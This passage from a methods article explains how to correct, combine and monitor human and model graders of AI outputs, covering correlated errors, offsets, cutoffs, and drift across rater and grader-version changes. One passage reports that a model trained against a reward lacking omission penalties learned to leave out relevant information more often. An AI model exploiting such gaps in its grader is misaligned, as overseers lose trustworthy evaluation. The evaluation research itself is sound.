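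A panel of different models does better than repeated calls to one model, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel's errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the formula gives it only 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could never raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors contained models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

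The best single model roughly tied with the panel on one of the study's three language datasets and beat it on the other two, by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Picking that model in advance would require reference labels. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it might seem. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels, about one in eleven, were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about one in 5,000 by the study's calculation.

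These were language tests, so the figures for safety grading could differ. But other kinds of grader share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared ordinary language models with a specialised grader from another company and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the specialised grader's confident mistakes. Both types also scored below the human raters. The study lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but notes that its data can't distinguish between them.

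People make more varied mistakes than model graders do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human labels per item were worth four to six independent votes on the same datasets, roughly twice as many as the nine models provided.

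## Correcting scores and combining graders

Extra calls and extra graders do not remove a shared bias, so a team that considers a difference between raters an error needs another way to correct it. The first remedy in this table changes how raters arrive at their scores. The others adjust the scores afterwards, and each adjustment can correct more than the one above it.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
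| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer rubric, rater training | Misreadings and ambiguous rules | Many habits of scale use |
| Constant offset | Severity and leniency | Centrality and extremity |
| Linear rescaling | Centrality and extremity too | Odd use of particular scores |
| Full mapping between score distributions | Any uneven use of the scale | Items in the wrong order |
| Statistical model of the raters | Differences by topic or system, unequal workloads | Errors that all raters share |

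The offset, the rescaling and the full mapping use only the score. If a rater gives a 2 to both a harmless answer and a dangerous one, each method changes both scores to the same new number. These methods can correct for how a rater uses the scale, but not for the rater's misjudgments of particular answers.

### Changing the instructions

A team should settle its grading instructions before it estimates any correction, because new instructions can change a grader's severity. Sunkavalli had 11 model graders give Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five skill scores. Depending on the grader, the shift in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Small edits can also change scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) left the list of valid scores out of a prompt, and about 30% of the scores moved by a point.

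Instructions can also fix errors that adjusting the total can't. When six of Sunkavalli's graders scored each skill in a separate call, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Another option is to show a model grader how people judged similar answers. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,350 scenarios in which an AI agent writes a message for a user after reading material such as emails and calendars. For each scenario, people compared two drafts, marked whether each leaked private information or left out something relevant, and explained why. Four model graders then judged new drafts for the test scenarios, with and without these annotations in the prompt. The annotations raised the average kappa between graders from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions, and agreement rose on both for all six pairs of graders.

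Accuracy improved less than agreement between graders. The researchers labelled 60 drafts themselves to check the graders. Showing a grader the annotations for the other draft in the pair raised its average kappa with the researchers from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. The graders may therefore agree more partly because they rely on the same annotators, including their mistakes. Two of the four graders also got slightly worse on omissions, though 60 drafts are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that. The method needs human annotations for every scenario, so it suits a team that tests many models on a fixed set of prompts better than one that scores new conversations every day.

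### An offset on two invented raters

To calculate a rater's offset, the analyst subtracts the average reference score on the anchor items from the rater's average score on them. The analyst then subtracts the offset from all the rater's scores. In this invented example, Eva and Finn score five anchors for harm from 0 to 10. Eva scores everything 2 points too high, while Finn's scores cover a narrower range than the reference scores.

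| Reference | Eva | Eva, offset | Finn | Finn, offset | Finn, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 corrects all of Eva's scores. Finn's scores are 1 point too high on average, and subtracting 1 corrects the average but leaves the mildest answer 2 points too high and the worst one 2 points too low. If the team escalates answers that score 7 or more, it would have escalated the worst answer at Finn's original score of 7. The correction lowers that score to 6, so nobody reviews the answer, even though Finn's mean squared error has fallen from 3 to 2.

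A linear rescaling also changes the spread of the scores. Doubling Finn's scores and subtracting 6 gives the reference scores exactly. With a real rater, doubling the scores would also double any random error, so a score that varied by half a point from day to day would vary by a whole point.

### Tests on real graders

Sunkavalli tried these corrections on the 12 models that had scored the Portuguese essays. Each correction was estimated from a random set of human-scored anchors and applied to 400 other essays, with 200 repetitions. The pre-registered plan did not include these tests. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the graders.

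| Correction | Anchors | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear rescaling | 100 | 154 |
| Full mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors gave most of the benefit because the error in estimating the offset was already small compared with the grader's other errors. If those other errors have a standard deviation of *s*, an offset estimated from *n* anchors is off by about *s*/√*n*, which raises the total error to *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*). With *s* = 159, this gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, the same as the measured results. More anchors could hardly bring the error below 159, because the remaining error is disagreement with the human scores on particular essays. Some of that disagreement must come from the human scores, which were unreliable.

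Correction helps some graders much more than others. Before correction, Llama 3.3 had an error of 183 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 an error of 243, so Llama looked like the better grader. But Sonnet's scores were 189 points too low on average, while Llama's were only 30 too high. Removing this bias leaves an error of √(243² − 189²) = 153 points for Sonnet and √(183² − 30²) = 181 for Llama. A team that can collect a few anchors should therefore compare graders by their error after correction.

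The difference between the offset and the linear rescaling is small enough to be chance, but the full mapping, which matches percentiles, did clearly worse on average. Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting, meaning that it followed accidents in the 100 anchors. Most of the gap has a simpler explanation. After a perfect mapping, the grader's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the reference scores. If that standard deviation is *s* and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, their typical difference is

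s × √(2 × (1 − r))

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the graders' average correlation with them was 0.515. With these values, the formula gives an error of 177 points without accounting for any overfitting, close to the measured 178. By contrast, the straight line that minimises squared error leaves an error of *s* × √(1 − *r*²), or 154 points, the same as the linear rescaling achieved.

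The line gets its lower error by pulling uncertain scores towards the average. Its corrected scores have a standard deviation of about 93 points, roughly half that of the reference. An essay whose reference score is 360 points above average receives, on average, a corrected score about 95 points above average. The line is a sensible way to guess individual scores from weak evidence, but it produces very few extreme scores. The full mapping keeps the extremes but sometimes gives them to the wrong essays. The better correction depends on whether the team needs the best guess for each item or a realistic spread across all of them.

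### The same corrections at a cutoff

Sunkavalli also set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, an inexpensive Amazon model that scored essays 148 points too low on average. A wrongful fail is an essay that passes on the reference score but fails on the grader's score, and a wrongful pass is the reverse. Both rates are shares of all essays.

| Correction (100 anchors) | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes | Total |
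| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear rescaling | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Full mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The offset more than halved total errors, but it raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a wrongful pass is *c* times as harmful as a wrongful fail, the total harm goes from 56 + *c* to 10 + 16*c*, so the correction makes matters worse once *c* exceeds about 3. In safety work, where a pass might release a dangerous answer, *c* could easily be higher. The team would then need a stricter cutoff for the corrected scores.

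With the full mapping, the grader wrongly passes as many items as it wrongly fails, so its overall pass rate matches the reference. A published safety rate would therefore be correct, even though the grader misclassified 28% of the items.

Human raters did far better where they could be compared with the graders. Measured against a trained rater's scores on one set of English essays, uncorrected graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while a second trained rater wrongly failed 4%. Sunkavalli concludes that no grader in the panel should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after correction.

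### Keeping or dropping weak graders

A team with several graders can correct each one's scores and combine them all, or keep only the best graders. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* compares these approaches on four benchmarks where graders choose the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The panels had 38 to 174 graders. Each of 100 repetitions used half of the items to estimate the graders' accuracy and fit the calibration, and the other half to test the result.

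The method weights each vote by log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the grader's accuracy. A grader that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0. A grader that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the opposite answer and is as useful as the 70% grader's vote. A fitted curve then converts the combined votes into a calibrated probability. This last step is needed even when each grader is calibrated, because combining calibrated scores can produce a miscalibrated result.

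The study measures results by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one that always says 50% scores 0.69.

| Benchmark | All graders | Five most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before the final calibration step, dropping weak graders looked better. On JudgeBench, the top five graders were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel did better except on LLMBar, where the ten best graders did about as well as all 53.

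These losses are suspiciously low. In one JudgeBench test, accuracy rose from 74% to 99.9% after calibration, although the fitted curve's only input was the panel's combined probability. Even a plain majority vote went from 70.4% to 100%. This could happen if the data recorded nearly every correct answer as the same class, since the curve could then succeed by always predicting that class. The comparison would then provide little evidence about the value of weak graders.

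In theory, if a team knew exactly how every pattern of votes related to the truth, an extra vote could never make its probabilities worse on average, because the team could ignore it. In practice, teams have to estimate those relationships from limited labels, so adding a weak grader can make the probabilities worse.

Li and colleagues provide separate evidence from ten model graders in their Jury-on-Demand study. The graders judged whether source documents supported answers, and the study used Kendall's tau to measure how closely their rankings of the answers matched those from human scores. A simple average of the six best graders reached a tau of 0.65, but an average of all ten reached only 0.58 because the weakest had large biases. Weighting all ten by regression raised it back to 0.65. The study's main method, which predicts which graders are likely to be right on each item and gives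 them more weight, reached 0.68. Here, keeping the weak graders and weighting them brought little gain over dropping them.

### Turning votes into probabilities

When graders give only yes-or-no labels, the team must convert votes into a chance of harm. Vote shares tend to be underconfident and the Dawid–Skene model is overconfident, and neither gave Singer and colleagues trustworthy probabilities without further correction.

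Dawid–Skene can be overconfident because it assumes that graders' errors are independent. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time, harm is as likely as not, and all three say "harmful". If their errors are independent, the odds of harm are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add nothing and the probability is still 80%. Singer and colleagues prove that a combination using the true probabilities is perfectly calibrated, so the miscalibration comes from the estimates and assumptions used in their place.

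They tested a simple repair called temperature scaling, which raises the odds to the power 1/*T* and chooses *T* to fit a labelled sample. In the invented example, *T* = 3 turns odds of 64 to 1 into 4 to 1, which gives the correct probability of 80%. The table shows average calibration errors, in percentage points, over the 39 datasets labelled by people. GLAD is the model that allows for item difficulty, and CrowdFM is a neural network trained to combine labels.

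| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped the vote share, perhaps partly because no value of *T* changes a unanimous vote, which stays at 100% however often unanimous panels are wrong. Averaging the vote share with Dawid–Skene's probability before scaling reduced the error to 8.5 points, but Dawid–Skene did better alone.

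The evidence on model graders is weaker. The paper gives conflicting figures for its crowds of language models, with an error for vote shares of 1.5 points in one place and 9.2 in another. Dawid–Skene had a larger error both times, at 8.9 and 17.1 points. One would expect this if models share more errors than people do. Dawid–Skene is attractive because it needs no reference labels, but a team still needs them to use its probabilities.

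### When calibration did harm

Li and colleagues also tried correcting each grader's scores before building their jury. They used isotonic calibration, which fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher raw score can't get a lower corrected one. The jury's correlation with human scores rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers were supported by their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on whether summaries were complete.

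A staircase can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can give them the same score. On one set of summaries, it turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s, and the model's correlation with people's scores fell from 0.62 to 0.54. It gave some of the other graders the same score for every answer, so their correlations couldn't be computed. Keeping decimals would avoid some of these ties, since a 5 could become 4.4 and a 4 could become 3.9.

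Gemini's overall result hides this damage. Its correlation on completeness fell in all three datasets, from 0.60 to 0.58, from 0.37 to 0.36 and from 0.62 to 0.54, but rose from 0.46 to 0.51 when the datasets were combined. The researchers had fitted a separate staircase for each dataset, which probably brought each dataset's average into line with human scores but blurred the differences within it. A team that looked only at the combined figure could have adopted a correction that made the grader worse at ranking summaries in all three datasets.

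### Choosing a correction by use

If the scores are only used to **rank systems**, and the same raters score every system on the same prompts, an offset correction is unnecessary because it moves every system's average equally. A linear rescaling changes the gaps between averages but keeps their order. The error to look for is one that affects one system differently, as with the grader that exaggerated the gap between two counselling systems. Finding it requires human scores for a sample from every system. If different raters scored different systems, the team needs a rater model and enough shared items to link the raters.

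Ranking by a success rate is different, because the rate depends on a cutoff. Suppose all of system X's answers deserve a 3 for harm, while half of system Y's deserve a 1 and half a 5. If 4 or more counts as a successful attack, X's rate is 0% and Y's is 50%. A grader who scores one point too high gives X a 4 every time, which raises X's rate to 100% and leaves Y's at 50%.

If the team **applies a threshold** to the scores, it should correct each rater and then set the cutoff by how bad each kind of mistake is. With calibrated probabilities, an answer is worth reviewing when its chance of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + *c*), where *c* is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to review a harmless one. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cutoff is about 5%. The anchors should then include many answers with a chance of harm near 5%, where an error can change the decision, even if other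 answers mostly determine the average calibration error.

If the scores train a model, differences between answers to the same prompt matter most. Tamber and colleagues generated four drafts per prompt, had a grader compare them in pairs, and subtracted the group's average reward from each draft's reward. This cancels any constant leniency, provided the same grader judges the whole group. But OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a constant bias in the safety scores doesn't cancel. If a grader takes the same amount off two answers' safety scores, the more helpful answer loses more reward, which can push training towards a refusal.

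A grader that misses one kind of error is more dangerous in training than one that is off by a constant amount, because the model can learn to exploit the gap. Tamber and colleagues trained one reward model on the human preferences and leak labels but not the omission labels. A small model trained with it leaked in 27.8% of test scenarios, down from 56.1%, but left out relevant information in 62.4%, up from 53.4%. Rescaling that reward would not have added the missing penalty for omissions. When the grader was instead given the full human annotations for each prompt, the trained model leaked about as rarely (28.6%) and left out relevant information less often (51.2%).

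### Rare and severe harms

A correction that works on anchors may fail on the harms a safety team worries about most. If one answer in 1,000 is severely harmful, a random set of 100 anchors has a 90% chance of containing none. The correction at the top of the scale is then a guess based on milder cases, and a least-squares line will tend to pull the severe cases towards the middle.

The obvious solution is to add severe examples, but this raises the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Suppose a grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If half the anchors are harmful, about 95% of the flagged ones will be harmful. In ordinary use, with one harmful answer in 1,000, fewer than 2% of flagged answers will be. The team has to adjust the probabilities for the real rate of harm, which it may know only roughly.

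It also takes many severe examples to show that a grader catches them. A grader that misses one in ten would still catch all 30 severe anchors about 4% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 anchors.

New material can differ from the anchors in kind as well as in severity. The severity of Sunkavalli's graders shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and English essays. When Li and colleagues tested their jury on summaries from sources it had not trained on, it beat a simple average on three of the four datasets but scored lower on the fourth (0.63 against 0.68). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports that calibration carried over well from hard items to easy ones but only partly from easy items to hard ones. The doubt about that paper's labels applies to this result too.

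A grader may also fail to recognise a severe harm. If it has never seen a particular route to a nerve agent, it may score the instructions 0, the same as a cake recipe, and any correction based on the score alone will treat the two alike. Specialists therefore have to read some of the low-scoring answers. These answers have to be chosen from dangerous subjects, because a random sample would contain almost no severe cases.

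## Keeping scores comparable when raters or grader versions change

A correction that works today can be wrong next month, because raters join and leave and companies replace the models used as graders. Anyone tracking a safety score over time therefore has to separate changes in the AI system from changes in its raters and graders.

### How a change of staff moves the average

Suppose raters score batches of answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. Let θ_t be the system's state in batch *t*, meaning the average score its answers would get from one rater chosen as the standard. Let γ_r be rater *r*'s offset from that standard, which is negative for a severe rater. Each score is then

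score = θ_t + γ_r + random error

If rater *r* supplies a share *s_rt* of the scores in the batch, the random errors mostly average out and leave

raw average in batch t = θ_t + Σ_r s_rt × γ_r

The sum on the right is the composition term. It depends on who did the scoring and how much of it, not on the system. Between two batches, the raw average changes by

change in θ + Σ_r (change in r's share) × γ_r

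In this invented example, Ana is the standard and Ben scores 1 point lower than Ana.

| Batch | Ana's share | Ben's share | System's state | Raw average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| April, system unchanged | 50% | 50% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| April, system improved | 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 7.0 |

Hiring Ben makes the system look worse if it stays the same and hides the improvement if it gets better by half a point. The team can tell these cases apart because Ana and Ben both scored answers in April, which shows the gap between them. If Ben had taken over completely on 1 April, the change in the average would combine the system's change with Ben's offset, and the team couldn't separate the two using the scores alone.

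### The interviewing agent that seemed to stand still

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a real case in which the two changes almost cancelled. They studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. Their checklist covered nine families of problems, including latency (slow replies), video freezes and poor conversation structure. The stability index was the average of the nine family scores. Reviewers could also flag a critical failure.

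Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, and reviewer B joined in May. On the batches they shared, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in individual scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito removed the reviewers' offsets, it rose by 0.102 a month, with a standard error of 0.021. The composition term accounts for the difference. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 and the raw average by 0.13. Over the same period, B went from scoring none of the recordings to 112 of 260, or 43%. Multiplying 0.43 by −0.79 gives −0.34, which matches the gap between the two increases apart from rounding.

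B was stricter than A on the index but flagged critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%. Within shared batches, B's rate was 2.2 percentage points lower. The change of staff therefore hid an improvement on the index and exaggerated one on critical failures. The raw critical-failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month, while the adjusted rate fell by 0.78, which could be due to chance. A single correction for B's harshness would have lowered B's critical-failure rate further and moved it away from A's.

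The gap also varied across checklist items. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two agreed on freezes. Zhang and Esposito explain that reviewers differ most when judging a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least when recording an event, such as whether the video froze. The same is probably true of safety criteria, so raters should agree more readily on whether an answer names a drug dose than on how alarming its tone is.

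### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment is exact only if each reviewer's offset stays the same from batch to batch. On the index, B's gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine shared batches, which is more than chance would produce. This variation has little effect on the overall trend. In the 10 August batch, for example, the gap was 0.68, so applying a correction of 0.79 to 43% of the recordings overstates the batch average by about 0.05, compared with a total rise of 0.48. A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose by 0.124 a month.

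The assumption is much weaker for critical failures. B's flag rate was lower than A's in each of the first five shared batches, by as much as 7.2 points, but from mid-July the two rates were within 0.6 points of each other. A fixed correction is too small for most of May and June and unnecessary in August. B may have become stricter, or there may have been fewer failures to disagree about.

The comparison is also valid only if A and B received equally difficult recordings within each batch and the mix of interviews stayed comparable between batches. The recordings carry no information about the candidate or the job, so Zhang and Esposito could check the mix only indirectly. In company records, software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. Some of the apparent improvement could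 come from different candidates with different equipment.

The study had only three reviewers, and the third scored 47 recordings in a single batch. It shows that a change of staff *can* hide a trend of this size, but comparing two people isn't enough to tell how large the gap between reviewers usually is.

Esposito is also chief economist of micro1, the Silicon Valley AI company that owns the agent. *The Next Productivity Engine* (Paik, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an article on micro1's website, and *Professor Mark Esposito*, a staff biography from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, both give him that title. He and Zhang had used the company's records before, in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), to study the market for expert evaluators. His position gives him an interest in finding that the agent improved, but the rise in A's unadjusted scores is reassuring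 because it doesn't depend on the choice of statistical model. Zhang and Esposito also say that their data can't show whether the evaluation programme caused the improvement.

### A new grader version is a new rater

When a company replaces one version of a model grader with another overnight, the raw average changes by the full difference between the two versions' offsets. Usually nobody plans any overlap, because the grader's name on the dashboard stays the same.

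Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders included five such replacements. The averages below are in points above or below the human reference on the 1,000-point scale, and the shifts were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Change of version | Old average | New average | Shift | Weighted kappa with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | Fell |
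| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in different directions, even within one family, since Sonnet first became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' scores would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing.

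Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would be silent, meaning that severity would change while agreement with the reference stayed the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. The averages suggest an explanation, since agreement rose when the new version's average was closer to the reference and fell when it was further away. Llama's average dropped 71 points, from about 30 above the reference to about 40 below it, so its distance from the reference hardly changed, and neither did its agreement. A team that monitored only agreement would probably have missed the drop.

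A team can check for a shift directly by having both versions score the same items and testing whether the average difference is zero. Sunkavalli simulated this check by drawing repeated samples from the audit's scores. With 20 essays, it caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time and raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases where nothing had changed. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays. A check on weighted kappa caught the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays, but it doesn't show the shift's direction or size, both of which a team needs to correct the scores. These simulations were not part of the pre-registered plan.

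The number of items should depend on the smallest shift that would matter. If δ is that shift and σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two versions, then an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level takes roughly

n = 8 × (σ / δ)²

In Sunkavalli's data, σ ranged from 47 to 104 points, so 20 essays would be enough to reliably detect shifts of about 30 to 66 points. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many essays.

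### When an offset can't repair the change

Sunkavalli ran every model through one company's hosted service, so some of the shifts could have come from the service rather than the models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using downloadable models with fixed weights. They had old and new versions from three model families score the same research proposals, and each family's scoring changed in a different way.

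Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.33 standard deviations. This was mostly a shift in the average, which an offset can remove, but the ranking also changed somewhat. Switching versions replaced 37% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30%, though scoring everything twice with one version also replaced about 25%.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a set of 48 anchor proposals but by only 0.11 on other proposals, though the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. The average change was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled. Gemma 4 was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so no constant correction can make the two versions' scores comparable.

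Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each, so a manager who read a few explanations would have found nothing wrong. The failure was limited to this kind of task, since the model could tell good code reviews from bad ones.

Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 calls on anchors to check for three problems in this order. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the team shouldn't use the new version. If the ranking of items has changed by more than it does between repeat runs, the team should either rescore the old items with the new version or keep the old version. An offset is enough only if the average alone has moved. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the rule also gave sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models.

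The shift measured on anchors can be larger or smaller than the shift on other answers. It was larger for Gemma but smaller for GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the other proposals. The old and new grader versions should therefore also both score a sample of recent ordinary answers.

### Has the system changed, or the grader?

When a daily safety score falls, the AI system may have become worse or the grader may have become harsher. Anchors, which are old, fixed answers with fixed human labels, can separate the two explanations because a change in the system can't alter the grader's scores on them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) bases a monitoring method on this fact. The grader regularly re-scores the anchors, and a change in its average gap from the human labels indicates that the grader has changed.

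The method needs enough anchors. Li simulated streams of 1,200 scored answers and switched the grader from one Gemini model to a slightly more lenient one after the 300th answer. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 on each. When Li instead made the grader much harsher, the sparse anchors showed the change so slowly that the method wrongly attributed it to the AI system in 48 of 60 streams on the first dataset.

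Frequent checking causes false alarms unless the test accounts for repeated checks. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, a common practice, raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. If checks are independent, even a monthly check at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Li's own test works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by a number above 1 if the grader's gap has moved in the suspected direction and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the grader hasn't changed, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A team can therefore check after every anchor and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

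### Drift that all raters share

Overlap between raters, like a fitted rater model, can't reveal a drift they have in common. Suppose every rater becomes more lenient by the same amount *d*. Since the shares add up to 1, the raw average becomes

(θ_t + d) + Σ_r s_rt × γ_r

When raters drift together, the gaps between them stay the same, so the drift looks exactly like an improvement in the system. This could easily happen on a safety team, where raters who attend the same meetings may relax a rule together, and people who see fewer dangerous answers each month may start to judge the remaining ones differently.

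Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that A and B could both have become more generous between March and August, which would make A's own trend wrong as well as the adjusted one. They could have tested for this with fixed anchors, by having A re-score some March recordings in August, undated and mixed in with new ones. If A scored the old recordings half a standard deviation higher than before, most of the apparent improvement would be drift.

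They instead used an outside outcome, support tickets filed by candidates. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers, and it supports the view that the agent improved. But it is fairly weak. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly level while technical tickets and the number of interviews grew. The relative number of interview tickets and the review scores also each moved fairly steadily in one direction, so any other steady trend would have seemed to agree with them. A safety team could use user reports and confirmed incidents in the same way, although the worst harms may be too rare to form a trend.

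Anchors can become outdated too. Li notes that if the standard changes, the old labels no longer represent it, so a gap between the grader and the anchors may not mean the grader has drifted. If a company starts allowing general information about drug doses, a rater who follows the new policy will seem to have become lenient. The team should relabel the anchors under the new policy and keep the old labels. The difference between the two sets shows how much of a change in scores comes from the policy.

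### A monitoring routine

Suppose a team of five people scores 2,000 answers a month from 0 to 10, and a model grader also scores all of them. The team should first pin the grader by requesting an exact dated version instead of a name that the provider can point to a newer model, and should record the prompt and temperature with every score. Pinning doesn't keep a model available. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the audit and found out because the study regularly re-scored 12 fixed essays. A team should therefore test a replacement while the old version still works.

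In every batch, at least two people need to score some of the same answers. If two people score each of 200 answers a month, each of the five people shares about 80 answers with colleagues. If the difference between two people's scores varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points, 80 answers are enough to estimate a person's average difference from those colleagues to within about 0.4 points. It also helps if at least one person works on every batch, as A did, because that person's scores give a trend that needs no adjustment for staff changes.

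The team should mix unmarked anchors into ordinary work each month. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, catching a shift of 1 point takes about 32 anchors, and catching half a point takes about 128. People may remember striking answers, so the team needs a larger stock of anchors to rotate through. Testing at the 1% level instead of 5% reduces the chance of a false alarm over 12 monthly checks from 46% to about 11%, but requires roughly 50% more anchors.

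Systems that change faster need more frequent evaluation. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about their agent would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. The plausible range was one to 21 weeks, so five weeks is only a starting point for other teams until they estimate their own figure.

Reports should give each rater's share of the work and their severity on each criterion. An overall judgment is also worth keeping. When a test version of the interviewing agent got worse in May and June, its average overall impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine checklist scores barely moved, evidently because the checklist didn't cover the problem.

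Before switching to a new grader version, the team should have both versions score the anchors and a sample of recent answers. If only the average has moved, the team can estimate a new offset. In Sunkavalli's simulation of the 133-point drop, anchoring each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline to almost zero on average, though any single use was typically off by about 7 points. Every chart that spans the switch should show its date.
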